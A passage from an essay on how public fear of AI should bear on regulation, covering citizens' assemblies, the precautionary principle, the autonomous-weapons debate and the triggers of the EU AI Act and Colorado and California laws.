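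Turning the values behind a fear into a rule is also hard. In a reply to Kahan, Stocker (2008) writes that the values that emotions express are usually available "only in outline." Huang, in *Diverse Conceptions of Emotions in Risk Regulation*, adds that people of different ages, sexes and backgrounds feel differently about the same risk, so a government would still have to choose whose feelings to follow. Kahan's theory may also explain less about AI than about guns or drugs, since majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in Pew's survey worried that the government would regulate AI too little.

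Officials can avoid some of this difficulty by asking people which rules they want instead of how they feel. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that citizens in several countries strongly support regulating AI. They generally put safety before innovation and prefer public oversight to self-regulation by companies. The study concludes that current policy often doesn't match these preferences. These preferences are not gut fear, and a government can take them seriously without believing that any particular machine is dangerous.

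### When people have time to deliberate

A fear that rests on a mistake should weaken when people learn the facts, while an objection based on values should survive. Citizens' assemblies offer a way to check which is which. Organisers choose a varied group of residents largely by lottery, give them several days of talks and discussion, and ask them for recommendations.

In January 2025, organisers in the Liverpool area wrote to 21,000 households. About 50 of the residents who volunteered spent four days in March discussing AI and public data. Beckett and Fryer-Smith (2025), in *Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation*, asked them at the start and the end to rate the effect AI would have on society overall, from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive).

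| Answer | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 to 7 | 25 | 14 |
| 8 to 10 | 10 | 28 |
| Don't know | 6 | 0 |

Excluding the undecided, the share giving a high score rose from 28% to 62%. The number giving a low score also rose slightly, so the group became both more hopeful and more divided.

The programme in Liverpool was tilted towards optimism, so it is weak evidence that people stop worrying about AI once they understand it. On the first day, residents heard from the health service, the regional authority and the university, all of which had projects to present. The organisers meant the second day to cover the risks, but Beckett and Fryer-Smith report that only half the tables discussed them in any depth. Controversial uses of AI came up only briefly, on the third day. Almost everyone in the group had already heard of AI, and fewer had serious concerns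 than the evaluators expected.

At a public event at Harvard University, the audience heard a talk on the danger AI might pose to human survival, followed by a conversation that presented both sides. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of the risk, if companies developed advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who had known least about the subject changed their minds most. The audience was unusually worried to begin with, since published AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median estimate of 10% for a similar danger.

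People in both places seem to have moved towards the views they heard. They may have been learning or just going along with the speakers, and surveying them before and after does not show which. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used a better design in October 2025, when 202 Americans and a further 52 people from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on automated decisions. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compares them with control groups of 273 and 67 people who did not take part. A control group shows whether the discussion changed people's minds, but not whether the briefing was fair.

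The conditions people set for accepting a technology may be more useful to a government than their overall mood. In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. A hotel, for example, could already apply that rule to its payroll. Meta, Microsoft and other companies were partners in the forum and had an interest in learning how to win people over, although outside groups had checked the briefing materials.

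Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland reached a similar view the same month, without an industry partner. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), they summed it up as "AI, good servant, bad master" and wanted limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office and help for workers who have to change careers.

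### Precaution

Some people think a government should forbid a frightening technology until its makers prove that it is safe. This is a strong form of the precautionary principle. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* contrasts it with a weak form that applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such threats. Hardly anyone objects to the weak form. The strong form also covers lesser threats and puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk.

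Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A city that bans driverless taxis until someone proves them safe leaves its residents with human drivers, and according to Waymo's figures, more residents will be injured. Nobody can prove the ban safe either, so the principle forbids both the taxis and the ban.

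People find the precautionary principle helpful in practice, and *Precautions against What?* (Sunstein, 2005) argues that this is because they apply it to the risks that come to mind most easily and overlook the rest. If this is right, strong precaution is often gut fear in a more respectable form. A nervous hotel manager who applied the principle this way would remove the humanoid robot from the lobby but overlook the risks of the software agent.

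A defender of precaution can reply that some mistakes can't be undone. A government that bans a safe system can lift the ban next year, but it can't reverse a decision to allow a system that kills everybody. When new evidence is on the way, it is worth giving up some benefits to keep both choices open. The hypothetical inquiry was valuable for this reason, but it would have been worthless if the catastrophe were certain to happen before the findings arrived.

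In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein rejects the general precautionary principle but defends a narrower one for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Even then, he wants governments to consider what the precautions would cost and what dangers they would create. Precautions can also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of patients while a ban delays a drug that AI would have helped to find. That loss is far smaller than extinction but far more certain, and deciding which should count for more requires an estimate of the probability of extinction.

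The argument from irreversible harm therefore supports strong measures against a small class of dangers, and public fear does not determine which dangers belong to it. An AI system that could help someone make a pandemic virus might belong even if most people did not fear it, while the humanoid robot in the lobby would not, even if every guest complained about it.

### Killer robots and the public conscience

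Campaigners against autonomous weapons have cited public feeling as a legal ground for a ban. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the definition depends on what a weapon does, not how it looks, although the nickname "killer robots" suggests a mechanical soldier.

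The legal argument uses the Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the 1899 Hague peace conference. In its modern wording, people in war whom no treaty covers are still protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience." Campaigners argue that if most people find it abhorrent for a machine to decide whom to kill, that revulsion counts in law. They cite blinding laser weapons, which countries banned in 1995 before any army had used them widely. But lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only helps judges interpret other rules. The International Court of Justice discussed the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but did not find them unlawful in every circumstance.

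The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 to find out whether the revulsion was as widespread as Human Rights Watch claimed. *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) reports that a majority opposed fully autonomous weapons and that undecided people leaned towards caution. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that opposition was stronger among people with military connections than among the general public, and strongest among troops on active duty. This pattern is hard to attribute to ignorance of war or to the influence of films.

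Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, suspected that the answers depended on what people imagined when they heard the question. In survey experiments he published in 2016, he gave respondents different scenarios to read. People were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and more willing to use them if they would protect American soldiers. "All of a sudden those morals qualms go away," he later told students, as quoted in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Support was also higher when the question was about costs and benefits than when it was about morality, even if respondents had read that the weapons would be less effective than human forces.

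Carpenter objected that this was the wrong way to measure the public conscience. Horowitz agreed that her survey had shown widespread opposition, and in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) he called it the starting point for his own. They differ mainly about what the opposition means. Someone who thinks torture is wrong might approve of it after reading about a hidden bomb, and people would disagree about whether this revealed his real view or a moment of weakness. Horowitz's experiments may also have set one fear against another, because reading that an enemy is building these weapons gives respondents a new fear, and with it a reason to support building them.

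Either way, a feeling that depends so much on context is a shaky basis for a permanent rule. It would be a stronger basis if it survived a good briefing on both the weapons and the enemy, which the assemblies try to provide. Knowing why people object would also help. A later survey experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, looked separately at worries about accidents, responsibility for a wrongful killing and the indignity of death by machine. Better engineering might settle the worry about accidents, but it would not address the indignity.

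The governments that would have to agree on a treaty are still divided. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) set out the campaigners' case against these weapons, citing unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability. People can debate all of these concerns without measuring how much revulsion anyone feels. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

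Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. The 128 members agreed on 21 November to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an agreement, and their experts will recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement," while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

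A month earlier, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an agreement to regulate autonomous weapons. That vote is arguably better evidence of the public conscience than an opinion poll, since governments had years to consider the issue. But neither the vote nor, so far, the Martens Clause has bound the countries that object.

### What triggers the rules in force

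Some AI rules already in force apply to a system because of its power and others because of its use, regardless of how frightened anyone is.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models have "high-impact capabilities." These companies must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add a model trained with fewer based on what it can do. Training calculations are easy to count before anyone has tested the model, but they are only a rough guide to its abilities because engineers keep finding ways to build more capable models with fewer calculations.

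The same law has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, regardless of the model's size. For example, an employer may not use AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Doubts about the software's accuracy are part of the case against it, but many people would object even more to a perfectly accurate version. This part of the law comes closest to banning something because people won't accept it, and it came out of several years of legislative debate rather than a sudden fright.

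Colorado regulates automated systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a home. The first version of its law drew a lawsuit and criticism from the federal government, and the state replaced it with a narrower act in 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law But the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). In July 2026 the state was still collecting comments on the detailed rules. EPIC's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) is one of those comments, and also covers a second Colorado act, on chatbot safety.

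Public alarm had more to do with California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026. Parents whose teenage children had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots campaigned for rules, and the story got national attention. The alarm was about particular products and a particular harm, and the resulting law is modest, though Breyer might have seen this as another case of the news choosing the agenda. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must regularly remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Alarm brought the subject to legislators' attention, but they still had to define which chatbots they meant and what the companies should do.

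The hotel's software agent shows how much the choice of trigger matters:

| Rule | Trigger | Would it cover the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for powerful models | Training calculations or assessed capability | Probably the company that built the underlying model, but not the hotel |
| Colorado's act on automated decisions | Use in important decisions about people | Only if the agent helped to decide something like whom to hire |
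| California's companion chatbot law | Use as a social companion | No |

A European hotel could therefore run the agent on a thoroughly tested model and still give it all of the hotel's passwords. A further California law, also in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Public fear could not have led an inspector to the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.
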